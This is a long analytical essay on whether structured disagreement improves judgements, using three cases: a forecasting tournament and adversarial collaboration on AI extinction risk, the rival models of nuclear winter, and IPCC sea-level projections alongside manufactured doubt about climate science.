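These are medians for separate questions, so the first three rows need not add up to the last. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never. The sceptics expected a long delay after AI had mastered most mental work because robots might lag behind, a few important tasks might still need people, and societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

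A forecast for the year 3023 isn't worth acting on. But the answers show that "sceptic" was a misleading label for several of these people, who thought even a 1% chance of catastrophe was alarmingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. The debate might have gone better if the two camps had argued about policy instead of probabilities.

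The other deep disagreement was over how far to trust long chains of reasoning. Sceptics stressed that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while the concerned group thought survival would require many things to go right. These starting points can produce very different estimates. Suppose five independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening. The risk of extinction is about 3% if all five must happen for humanity to die out, but about 97% if all five must happen for humanity to survive.

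Forecasting Research Institute staff described this as a difference in worldview. One reader of their summary objected that it would be a worldview only if the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, and that trusting them only for AI might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while a sceptic can simply point to the past. Both points are fair, and the study can't decide between them because it covered only AI.

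A third reader noticed evidence against the claim that each side understood the other. When the institute asked for the concerned group's best arguments, the group's own list began with the argument that survival needs many things to go right. The sceptics left it out of their version. They reproduced most of the other side's points, such as the speed of progress and the difficulty of controlling AI, but seem to have missed the assumption behind them.

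Participants could seem to agree about evidence while drawing opposite conclusions from it. They considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Across both camps, ten people thought that such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that powerful AI had arrived.

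### Who took part and who paid

Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately left out people with moderate views. That makes sense for studying a disagreement, but it makes the study a hard test of persuasion. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament with people who feared AI and still put the risk below 1%. People with less settled views might have moved more. With eleven people on each side, one or two participants could noticeably shift a median.

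The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour, so people chose how much to do. The sceptics' longer hours make it hard to attribute the stability of their views to a lack of effort. It is unclear whether the concerned group would have moved further towards the sceptics' views if they had spent as long on the sceptics' arguments.

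Open Philanthropy, whose large grants for work on AI risk were among those that worried Cremer and Kemp, paid for the study. Its staff also recommended some of the concerned participants and the sceptics' reading, and it supplied one of the experts who answered the sceptics' questions. Any resulting bias should have made the sceptics more worried, but they barely changed their views, so it can't explain the main result. The concerned group's recruitment matters more, because many of its members came through one funder and the effective altruism movement. Their high estimates are therefore probably correlated and shouldn't count as eleven independent opinions.

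The forecasts about cruxes were also unreliable. Participants first spent ten minutes considering what it would mean if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, and the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such incidents. They expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet half of those who became less worried during the study credited the political response. People seem to be poor judges of what will change their minds, which weakens any conclusion drawn from the scores.

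### Nine months of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which can track how opinions change without any organised debate. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published that June, compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times.

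| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Four months of structured argument in 2022 and two in 2023 barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts, but it later about halved in nine months. In 2025 superforecasters most often expected AI to be a technology of the decade. By 2026 they most often expected it to be a technology of the century, and on some questions they predicted faster progress than the experts did. Asked when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

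Recent advances may have changed the forecasts where argument had not. Both groups' averages rose, whereas the experts' average should have fallen towards the superforecasters' if the two groups had merely been copying each other. The superforecasters had also expected slower progress in 2022, so they had more to correct. This explanation is consistent with the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics said that demonstrations would move them more than theory.

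But the gap between superforecasters and experts narrowed so little that chance may explain some of the change. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels. The panel started with 60 superforecasters, so a change of 0.19 in the gap is about one and a half times its standard error. The evidence that the two groups together shifted upward is stronger than the evidence that they converged.

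The question was also about impact, and a technology can be as important as electricity without threatening anyone's survival. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Superforecasters may have accepted that AI will be powerful but still doubt as much as before that it will be deadly. The survey also does not rule out that argument had a delayed effect, since people who had heard the case for rapid progress may have recognised that progress more easily when it came.

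Forecasters may already have been making another shared mistake, which events could correct only later. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than seven months of the year remained, so both groups' forecasts were very probably too low again.

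The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

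## Nuclear winter and its rival climate models

Nuclear winter is the severe worldwide cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. Only a nuclear war could provide a decisive observation, whereas the dispute over AI and extinction will get some new evidence in 2030. Since 1983 scientists have argued about how bad nuclear winter would be, mostly by building rival models, so the subject is a good test of whether methodological disagreement exposes mistakes.

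### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat flash of a nuclear explosion ignites flammable material, and the blast wave then starts more fires by wrecking buildings and gas pipes. If enough of these fires merge, they can become a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises over the city and draws in wind from all sides. Otherwise, they may become a conflagration, in which the wind drives the flames along a moving front.

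The effect on the climate depends heavily on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes smoke out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, in about a week. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so smoke there can last for years and spread around the world. Soot, the black part of smoke, absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can carry the soot higher. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 rose from an altitude of 14 kilometres to 30 kilometres in this way. With enough soot in the stratosphere, temperatures and rainfall drop and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

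Researchers can estimate the amount of soot by multiplying five quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share lifted into the stratosphere.

Suppose a hundred bombs each burn 12 square kilometres, about the area of the Hiroshima firestorm. Most other figures below come from the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered.

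| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | 15 kg | 100 kg | 6.7 |
| Share of the fuel that burns | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 7.7 g | 20 g | 2.6 |
| Share lifted into the stratosphere | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 3,500 tonnes | 1.2 million tonnes | about 350 |

The lower fuel load is typical of a whole American city, and the higher one is what the scientists of 1983 assumed for city centres. The lower soot figure comes mainly from experimental fires, and the higher one from the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon and his colleagues. The range for lifting is rough. The National Academies calculated that the Australian fires lifted about 28% of their smoke into the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points.

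No factor varies by more than ten, but the results vary by about 350. It's unlikely that every factor would be at its extreme, though. Suppose that each range is equally reliable, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The squares of the logarithms then add up,

√((log 6.7)² + (log 2)² + (log 2.6)² + (log 10)²) ≈ 1.39,

and an equally reliable range for the result spans a factor of 10^1.39, or about 25. But the errors aren't independent, since densely packed fuel burns more intensely and sends smoke higher. If fuel load and lifting always rise and fall together, the factor is about 80. These two quantities account for most of the uncertainty in the example, and they turned out to be what the scientists were really arguing about.

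### The first models and a failed forecast

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated the effect on the climate in a December 1983 paper in *Science*. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war between the superpowers produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, and temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15 and −25°C.

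Their one-dimensional model calculated temperatures at different heights but had no winds, seasons or oceans, although they knew that the oceans would soften the cooling. Sagan (1983) nevertheless drew the "apparently inescapable" conclusion that the superpowers should quickly cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size. From then on, people could easily mistake an objection to the physics for an objection to disarmament, and vice versa.

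Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, predicted a milder nuclear winter in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986). Their three-dimensional model included winds that spread the smoke, rain that removed it and oceans that supplied heat. In the model, summer temperatures in the middle northern latitudes fell by about 12 degrees on average, roughly a third of the drop in the 1983 model, and recovered much sooner. Thompson and Schneider thought a global apocalypse very improbable but expected food shortages that could kill huge numbers of people outside the warring countries.

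This is an example of disagreement correcting an error, and the correction took less than three years. It's a weaker example of what pluralists want, because Thompson and Schneider weren't outsiders. They had studied the same problem since the early 1980s, and adding winds and oceans was the obvious next step for any climate modeller. Later work has only partly vindicated them. Joshua Coupe, who simulated nuclear winter with a modern model, told the earth science magazine Eos that temperatures came close to 10°C below normal. That is closer to the 1986 estimate than the 1983 one, but he found that the cold was worst after two or three years rather than in the first weeks.

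The modellers soon had a rare chance to test a forecast. In January 1991, shortly before the war over Kuwait, Sagan, Turco and others warned that smoke from burning oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt the monsoon and harvests in South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer replied on television that the smoke would stay low and rain would wash it out within days. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, which burned for months. The smoke darkened the sky at midday near the fires, and Sagan later wrote that it cooled the Gulf by 4 to 6°C. But little of it rose above about 6 kilometres, and the feared disruption in South Asia did not occur. Sagan admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

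The failed forecast is good evidence that soot doesn't always lift itself very far. It is weaker evidence about burning cities, because the wells were hundreds of separate fires that never merged into a firestorm.

### A hundred small bombs

The dispute revived in 2007, when Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and their colleagues asked what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war. In a later version, *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014), each country explodes fifty bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The fires produce about 5 million tonnes of soot, which rises into the stratosphere, where 37% of it remains after 8.7 years.

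In the 1983 paper, a war between the superpowers put only about 3.5 million tonnes of soot from urban fires into the stratosphere. The newer estimate for a hundred small bombs is higher, largely because modern models simulate sunlight lifting the soot.

The predicted harm to crops is severe. Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her collaborators used three climate models to estimate what 5 million tonnes of soot would do to Chinese agriculture, and got similar results from each, according to Physics Today's *From regional nuclear war to global food crisis*. This agreement is reassuring about the steps that follow from the soot estimate. But all three models started with the same amount of soot, so they would all be wrong if that figure was wrong.

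Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico questioned it. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fire itself, in a district modelled on part of Atlanta. They found that most of the soot stayed in the troposphere, where rain soon removed it. The simulated cooling was slight, brief and mostly around the Arctic.

A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then simulated fires of different intensities in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020).

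| | Robock and Toon's group | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot produced | 5 million tonnes | Up to 3.7 million tonnes | 5 million tonnes |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 20 g | 1,000 g | Total fixed in advance |
| Kind of fire | Firestorms | No firestorm | Weak and intense fires |
| Global cooling | Severe, for about a decade | Slight and brief | None, or about four years, depending on the fuel |

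Robock and Toon's group and Los Alamos roughly agree on how much soot the fires would produce, but this is a coincidence. The Los Alamos team made the extreme assumption that all the carbon in the burning fuel turned into soot. At that rate, 3.7 million tonnes of soot requires about 3.7 million tonnes of fuel, whereas 5 million tonnes of soot at Toon's rate requires 250 million. The two groups therefore differ by a factor of nearly seventy on how much would burn, but comparing only their soot totals would not reveal this, because an opposite difference in how much soot each tonne of fuel produces almost cancels it out.

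Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, likewise traces the different conclusions to the soot put into the climate models and to the kind of fire. In the Livermore team's simulations, when fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the smoke stayed low and had no effect on the global climate. When they burned 160 kilograms, about the fuel load reported for Hamburg before its 1943 firestorm, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the planet for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. The team didn't model any soot raining out as the plume rose, so even this estimate may be too pessimistic.

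The Livermore team could roughly reproduce either group's result by changing the fuel load. This is a much better crux than any that the sceptics and the concerned found in the debate over AI, and researchers can investigate it by surveying how much flammable material Indian and Pakistani cities contain.

So far, researchers have mostly guessed how much fuel cities contain. Toon's group estimated it from population, starting from about 11 tonnes per person, a figure for the developed world. Other researchers surveyed Washington, D.C., and found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use. Toon's 250 million tonnes, spread over the 1,200 square kilometres in the earlier example, would come to about 210 kilograms per square metre, which is more than Hamburg had. That might be right for the most crowded districts, but it's a high average to assume across a hundred targets.

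The evidence about firestorms is thin too. A common rule is that they need at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, but this minimum rests largely on an estimate for one city, Hiroshima. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area that burned in Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn. The National Academies therefore think it unlikely that every bomb would start a mass fire, although many climate modellers assume this.

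The Los Alamos model has the opposite problem. Critics point out that it lifted only about 6% of the soot into the stratosphere, even with a very heavy fuel load, and didn't reproduce the firestorms of the Second World War. This failure makes the model poor evidence that future firestorms won't happen.

Both sides also claim support from wildfires. Reisner and colleagues consider their results consistent with the limited long-term effects that large forest fires have had on the climate. In Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*, a scientist from the other camp cites smoke from the 2017 Canadian fires, which reached the stratosphere, as confirmation of the danger. They can both be right, because the Canadian fires showed that smoke can reach the stratosphere but didn't show how much would get there from a burning city.

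### Weapons makers and disarmers

Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, as Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) pointed out, so a finding that a small nuclear war would spare the rest of the world is convenient for the laboratory. Its best answer is that its scientists made several assumptions that should have exaggerated the danger. They assumed fifty times as much soot per kilogram of fuel as Toon did, and the National Academies think they would have found no detectable effect on the global climate if they had used measured values. Reisner has also told Eos that the question is still unresolved, which suggests he isn't trying to end the debate.

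Proponents of nuclear winter have commitments too. Sagan tied the theory to disarmament at the start, and Toon won an award in 2022 for reducing the risk of nuclear war. Open Philanthropy, whose influence worried Cremer and Kemp, gave Toon and Robock's project about $3 million. Toon responds by naming the theory's weak points himself. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture he gave in October 2026, lists fuel, smoke, lifting and rain among the uncertainties, and proposes satellite surveys of buildings and measurements of smoke that could prove him wrong.

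Livermore also designs nuclear weapons, but its scientists found that a regional war could cool the planet if the cities held enough fuel, which counts against the idea that employers dictated the results. Interests could still have affected which assumptions looked reasonable, even if nobody was dishonest. One group modeled a spread-out American district and the other modeled crowded cities where everything burns, and each choice favored the result people would expect from that group. Making both groups model the same city would be a better safeguard than asking about their motives.

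### The official assessments

In 2025, the National Academies proposed that several groups run different models with the same inputs, as climate scientists already do, so that any differences in the results come from the models. They concluded that scientists can simulate the climate's response fairly well but know much less about how cities burn, what the fires emit, and how ecosystems and societies would cope.

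The committee set out four scenarios, ranging from one warhead to 2,000, but ran no models and didn't estimate the scenarios' effects on the climate. Congress had also excluded radioactive fallout from the review, as Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Leaving out a disputed estimate makes consensus easier to reach, and consensus reports on climate change have sometimes left out uncertain processes too. The review also has a possible conflict of interest, because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, paid the National Academies for it. The committee nevertheless criticised assumptions on both sides.

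Forty years of disagreement between rival modellers have shown which unknowns matter most, reducing a list of doubts to a few things to measure. This is a real achievement, but the modellers did not discover those unknowns. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment had already reported, in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, that some experts doubted whether American or Soviet cities held enough fuel for firestorms. In 1986 an international committee, SCOPE, warned that nobody had measured smoke from fires of this size.

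Hardly anyone has funded the measurements. According to Toon's lecture notice, no federal agency has set up a research programme in forty years. Toon would benefit from such a programme, but he isn't the only one to complain. According to a summary by defensehub, James Scouras and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* (2024) that the US government's interest had collapsed since the 1980s. Disagreement can help researchers identify the right experiment, but if nobody funds it, the two sides can go on defending their assumptions indefinitely.

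The next assessment will come from the United Nations, which last studied the subject in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China voted in favour and the United States abstained. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel's 21 experts cover subjects from atmospheric science to economics and must report in 2027. They were still working in November 2026, when the scientists' organisation Pugwash published *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

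The UN's disarmament chief said in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (Nakamitsu, 2026) that the panel did not aim to be alarmist. But after the panel's first meeting, in September 2025, its deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and Nagasaki survivor, told The Japan Times and other reporters that it hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". His wish to prevent one is understandable, but a leader revealing a preference early is one of the better-supported causes of groupthink. One member, Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, is likely to object, as he helped write the laboratory's 2019 reply to Robock. New India Abroad reported his appointment in *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*.

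## Climate science: ice-sheet consensus and organised doubt

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known body that turns disputed science into official findings. It has published assessments of climate research for governments since 1990, and its authors have to agree on what the reports conclude. Critics think this requirement has hidden some of the worst possibilities. Companies and their allies have also used disagreement about the climate to delay action. Some researchers believe that fear of these opponents makes scientists understate the danger.

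### A range without fast ice loss

Much of Antarctica's ice flows into floating ice shelves, which slow the glaciers behind them. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated in about a month, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce either event.

Five years later, the IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions and on the model. This range assumed that the ice would keep flowing at its recent, faster rate but would not speed up further. When the IPCC instead assumed that ice loss would grow with global temperature, the top figure rose by 17 centimetres, to 76. It stressed that it couldn't say how likely either assumption was, and that nobody knew enough to give a best estimate. But the table in the summary for policymakers gave 59 centimetres as its highest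 figure.

The top of the range was also lower than in the previous report, from 2001, although scientists had become less sure about the ice. In 2001 the IPCC had considered a rapid ice-sheet response very unlikely in the 21st century, but it now acknowledged that new observations had reopened the question. The range shrank because the IPCC treated the other uncertainties differently.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, blamed the emphasis on agreement for leaving out extreme possibilities. Policymakers need to know about these too, because they fix on whatever number a report gives them. According to extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, the researchers found the same fault in estimates of how much carbon thawing soils would release and how much cutting emissions would cost. They suggested fewer full assessments and more short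 reports on single dangers, perhaps written by competing teams.

Susan Solomon and other IPCC authors replied in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), that this was misleading, because the summary did say in words that the ice might contribute more to sea-level rise. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that "numbers are powerful" and that readers often ignore the qualifications. The critics have the stronger argument. Oppenheimer had already complained in an interview with Peck, *Climate scientist questions consensus process* (2007), that Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of climate policy, was citing the published range as evidence that sea-level rise was no big deal.

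This failure differed from the one Janis described, in which Schlesinger kept quiet about the Bay of Pigs. Glaciologists disagreed openly about West Antarctica, and the IPCC handled their disagreement by giving no number for the ice sheet in its report. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, attribute the omission partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC selected its authors and how they worked together. A field can therefore have plenty of dissent and still look unanimous to anyone who reads only the summary. *Scientific consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, notes that some political philosophers make a similar complaint about other consensus reports.

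### Do climate scientists usually understate?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argued that the ice-sheet episode was part of a pattern. They compared the IPCC's past projections with what happened. The 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. At least one error went the other way, as the first report, in 1990, had predicted too much warming. Brysse and her co-authors call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and attribute it mainly to scientific norms of restraint, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one.

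The sea-level comparison was probably fair, even though it covers only 14 years. The IPCC had warned that natural swings could account for about 1 millimetre a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003, which would explain most of the gap. A natural swing should have reversed by now, but the rise has sped up. It averaged 3.7 millimetres a year from 2006 to 2018 and had reached about 4.5 by 2025.

The IPCC clearly understated sea-level rise for a time, but the evidence for the general claim that it understates climate change is weaker. That claim rests on a handful of projections, and the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite use overlapping data. Slangen (2022) found that the projections in the IPCC's 2013 report, which did allow for some faster ice flow, agree closely with observations since 2007. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change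 lacks supporting evidence*, the geologist Summer Praetorius objected that the op-ed relied mostly on individual extreme events, which nobody can forecast decades ahead. She thought the IPCC's long-term projections had been quite accurate.

### Structured expert judgement

If models leave out a process, researchers can ask the people who study it. Structured expert judgement also tests those experts. Each expert answers questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a low, a middle and a high figure. The truth should fall below the low figure only 5% of the time and above the high figure only 5% of the time. For an expert who judges her own uncertainty well, the truth should therefore fall outside about two ranges in twenty. She would miss eight or more by chance only about once in 2,400 attempts, so an expert who does that is almost certainly overconfident. The organisers give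 more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow enough to be useful.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used this procedure with 22 ice-sheet experts at two workshops in 2018 (*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, 2019). The experts discussed the questions and then answered them privately. Few changed their answers after seeing the combined results. For 5°C of warming by 2100, their weighted median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Adding the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers gave a median total of 111 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 238.

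The experts also estimated how likely bad outcomes are to occur together, which strongly affects tail risk. Suppose Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica each have a 5% chance of losing an extreme amount of ice. The chance that all three do so is one in 8,000 if the losses are independent, but one in 20 if the same warming always causes them together. Allowing for such links between ice sheets, and between processes within each, raised the estimates by about 15%.

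Weighting experts by performance removes bad guesses, but it can also reduce a varied panel to a very small one, which is awkward for pluralists. The final figures used only eight of the 22 experts, because the others had failed the accuracy test or misunderstood the task. The cut-off that gave the best score would have left two. Bamber and his co-authors kept eight partly so that both workshops would be represented.

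A good record on known quantities may also be a poor guide to events that nobody has seen. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* raises this objection and adds that experts tend to be overconfident. The forecasting tournament gives the objection some support, since accuracy on its near-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. The 22 opinions were also not independent. Bamber and colleagues think the high figures probably reflect, among other things, a new theory about collapsing ice cliffs, and one of the scientists who proposed that theory was on the panel.

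### The ice-cliff dispute

The theory, known as marine ice cliff instability, begins with the loss of an ice shelf, which exposes the glacier behind it as a cliff standing in the sea. A tall enough cliff breaks under its own weight. Where the ground slopes down inland, the break uncovers thicker ice and a taller cliff, so the retreat might keep itself going. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard added this process to a model of the whole Antarctic ice sheet. Based on a few observations of two glaciers, they assumed that cliffs begin to fail at 80 metres above the water and that those over 100 metres retreat by 10 metres a day. In the model's high-emissions scenario, Antarctica alone raised sea level by up to a metre by 2100.

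The IPCC handled this idea much better in 2021 than it had fast ice loss in 2007. The 2021 report's sea-level chapter, *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues), left ice cliffs out of its main range because so little was known about them. But it also gave a second range, labelled "low confidence", wide enough to cover both the ice-cliff model and the judgement of Bamber's experts. The table compares projections for 2100 with very high emissions, though the starting dates and scenarios differ slightly.

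| | Range | Share of outcomes the range covers | Fast ice-sheet collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | 26–59 cm | 5th to 95th percentile of models | Left out |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 62–238 cm | 5th to 95th percentile | Left to the experts |
| Fox-Kemper and colleagues, 2021, main range | 63–101 cm | 17th to 83rd percentile | Left out |
| The same, low confidence | 63–160 cm | 17th to 83rd percentile | Included |

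The bottom of the main range in 2021 was higher than the top of the range in 2007, so the earlier range was a poor guide even if the ice-cliff hypothesis is wrong. The 2021 chapter also described how several processes might combine to produce an extreme rise. The IPCC put the 95th percentile of this wider estimate at 2.3 metres but declined to say how likely such a rise was. Someone planning a flood barrier could therefore see both the range most scientists accepted and the larger rise a minority feared.

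Since then, the evidence has moved against the highest estimates. In 2021, DeConto, Pollard and others had already cut their own figure for Antarctica from about 1 metre to about 0.35 metres. Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues then tested the idea on Thwaites, a glacier the size of Great Britain, in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability* (2024). They removed its entire ice shelf at once in three models. The glacier behind it sped up and stretched, thinning by 100 metres a year or more near the front, so the cliff sank before a runaway collapse could start. They also forced the glacier back for 50 years into a deeper basin, where the cliffs would be taller, and removed the shelf again. The retreat stopped within a few years. Ice would have had to break off 25 times faster to start a runaway collapse.

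Agreement between three models is weaker evidence when they share an assumption, as the studies of nuclear winter and Chinese crops did. All three ice-sheet models used the same new rule for cliff failure, under which cliffs lower than 135 metres don't break, and the scientists who devised it think it probably understates the danger. But in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, Sun and Gudmundsson (2026) ran DeConto and Pollard's original rule in a more detailed model. The tall cliffs on fast-flowing glaciers sank again. The rule also predicted that some slow-moving ice should be retreating today, which it isn't.

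The dispute is about how fast ice cliffs collapse. "Everyone agrees that cliff failure is real," Mathieu Morlighem said in Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* (2024). Some supporters argue that the process is needed to explain sea levels in past warm periods, while others think those levels can be explained without it, according to *Climate model differences contribute deep uncertainty in future Antarctic ice loss*. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration's *Antarctica’s Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise* (2025) judged a sudden collapse of Thwaites in the next few decades less likely than scientists had feared, but called the longer outlook "grim". A study described in CPOM's *How satellite altimetry is improving projections of Antarctic ice loss* (2026) projects that by 2067 the glacier could be losing 180 to 200 billion tonnes of ice a year.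 That would raise the sea by about half a millimetre a year, which is serious but far from a runaway collapse.

DeConto and Pollard were probably wrong about how fast Antarctica would lose ice, but their dissent was useful because it gave other scientists a definite rule to test. Governments paid for some of the measurements through the Thwaites collaboration, which cost $50 million and employed more than 100 scientists over seven years. Research on nuclear winter has had no comparable programme.

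### How to manufacture a controversy

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a different kind of dissent. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the big American tobacco companies met a public relations firm in New York. They decided to insist that the science was unsettled and to fund research that would keep it looking unsettled. An executive at one of the companies wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway argue that a few well-connected physicists later used similar methods against the science of acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming.

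One of their examples is the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg founded to defend Ronald Reagan's missile shield. Seitz had also directed a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1989 the three men issued a report blaming the sun for most of the warming so far. They pointed out that much of it had come before 1940, when emissions were still small, and that the world had then cooled slightly while emissions soared.

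To support its argument, the report printed only part of a graph by the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues. That part showed the warming that carbon dioxide alone should have caused, which matched the temperature record badly. The rest of the graph added the effects of volcanoes and the sun, and with all three the match was good, so Hansen's team had already answered the objection in the same figure. Nierenberg presented the report to White House staff, who took it seriously. The IPCC considered the argument in 1990 and rejected it, but by then it had reached policymakers.

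The Marshall Institute misled people by leaving results out. Oreskes and Conway think the institute's physicists were cold warriors who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism, so money was probably not the main motive.

Their evidence is strongest for tobacco, because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. It is harder to say how much delay the physicists caused. Congress didn't pass a programme to cut the pollution behind acid rain until 1990, but coal-mining states and power companies would have fought it whatever the scientists said.

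### Can anyone recognise harmful dissent?

Motive is a poor test for telling useful dissent from sabotage. Fred Singer, one of the main villains of *Merchants of Doubt*, was right about the smoke from Kuwait's oil wells when Carl Sagan was wrong.

In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that dissent from a hypothesis damages science if it meets four conditions, none of which concerns motive. They distinguish producer risk, the risk of restricting a harmless product, from public risk, the risk of leaving people exposed to a harmful one. The right-hand column applies the four conditions to the Marshall Institute's report.

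| Condition | The 1989 report |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences | Unchecked warming |
| The dissenting research breaks established standards | It showed part of a graph and left out the part that answered it |
| It avoids producer risk at the public's expense | It treated needless regulation as the greater danger |
| Different people bear the two risks | Fuel companies would pay for regulation, and people everywhere would suffer from warming |

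They argue that such dissent does harm because scientists waste time answering endless objections and become afraid to study certain subjects or defend their conclusions firmly.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no test of this kind is reliable. People who disagree about the science will usually also disagree about whether the dissenters broke a standard, how bad the consequences would be and who would bear them. Sometimes a good dissenter wants to change the standard itself, as when Oppenheimer and his co-authors objected to relying on models alone. The test can also miss obvious cases. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism has done great harm, but it doesn't meet the third condition because it exaggerated a risk to the public. Biddle and Leuschner never claimed to cover every kind of harmful dissent, but their test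 works for a journalist or a funder only when industry is on the dissenting side.

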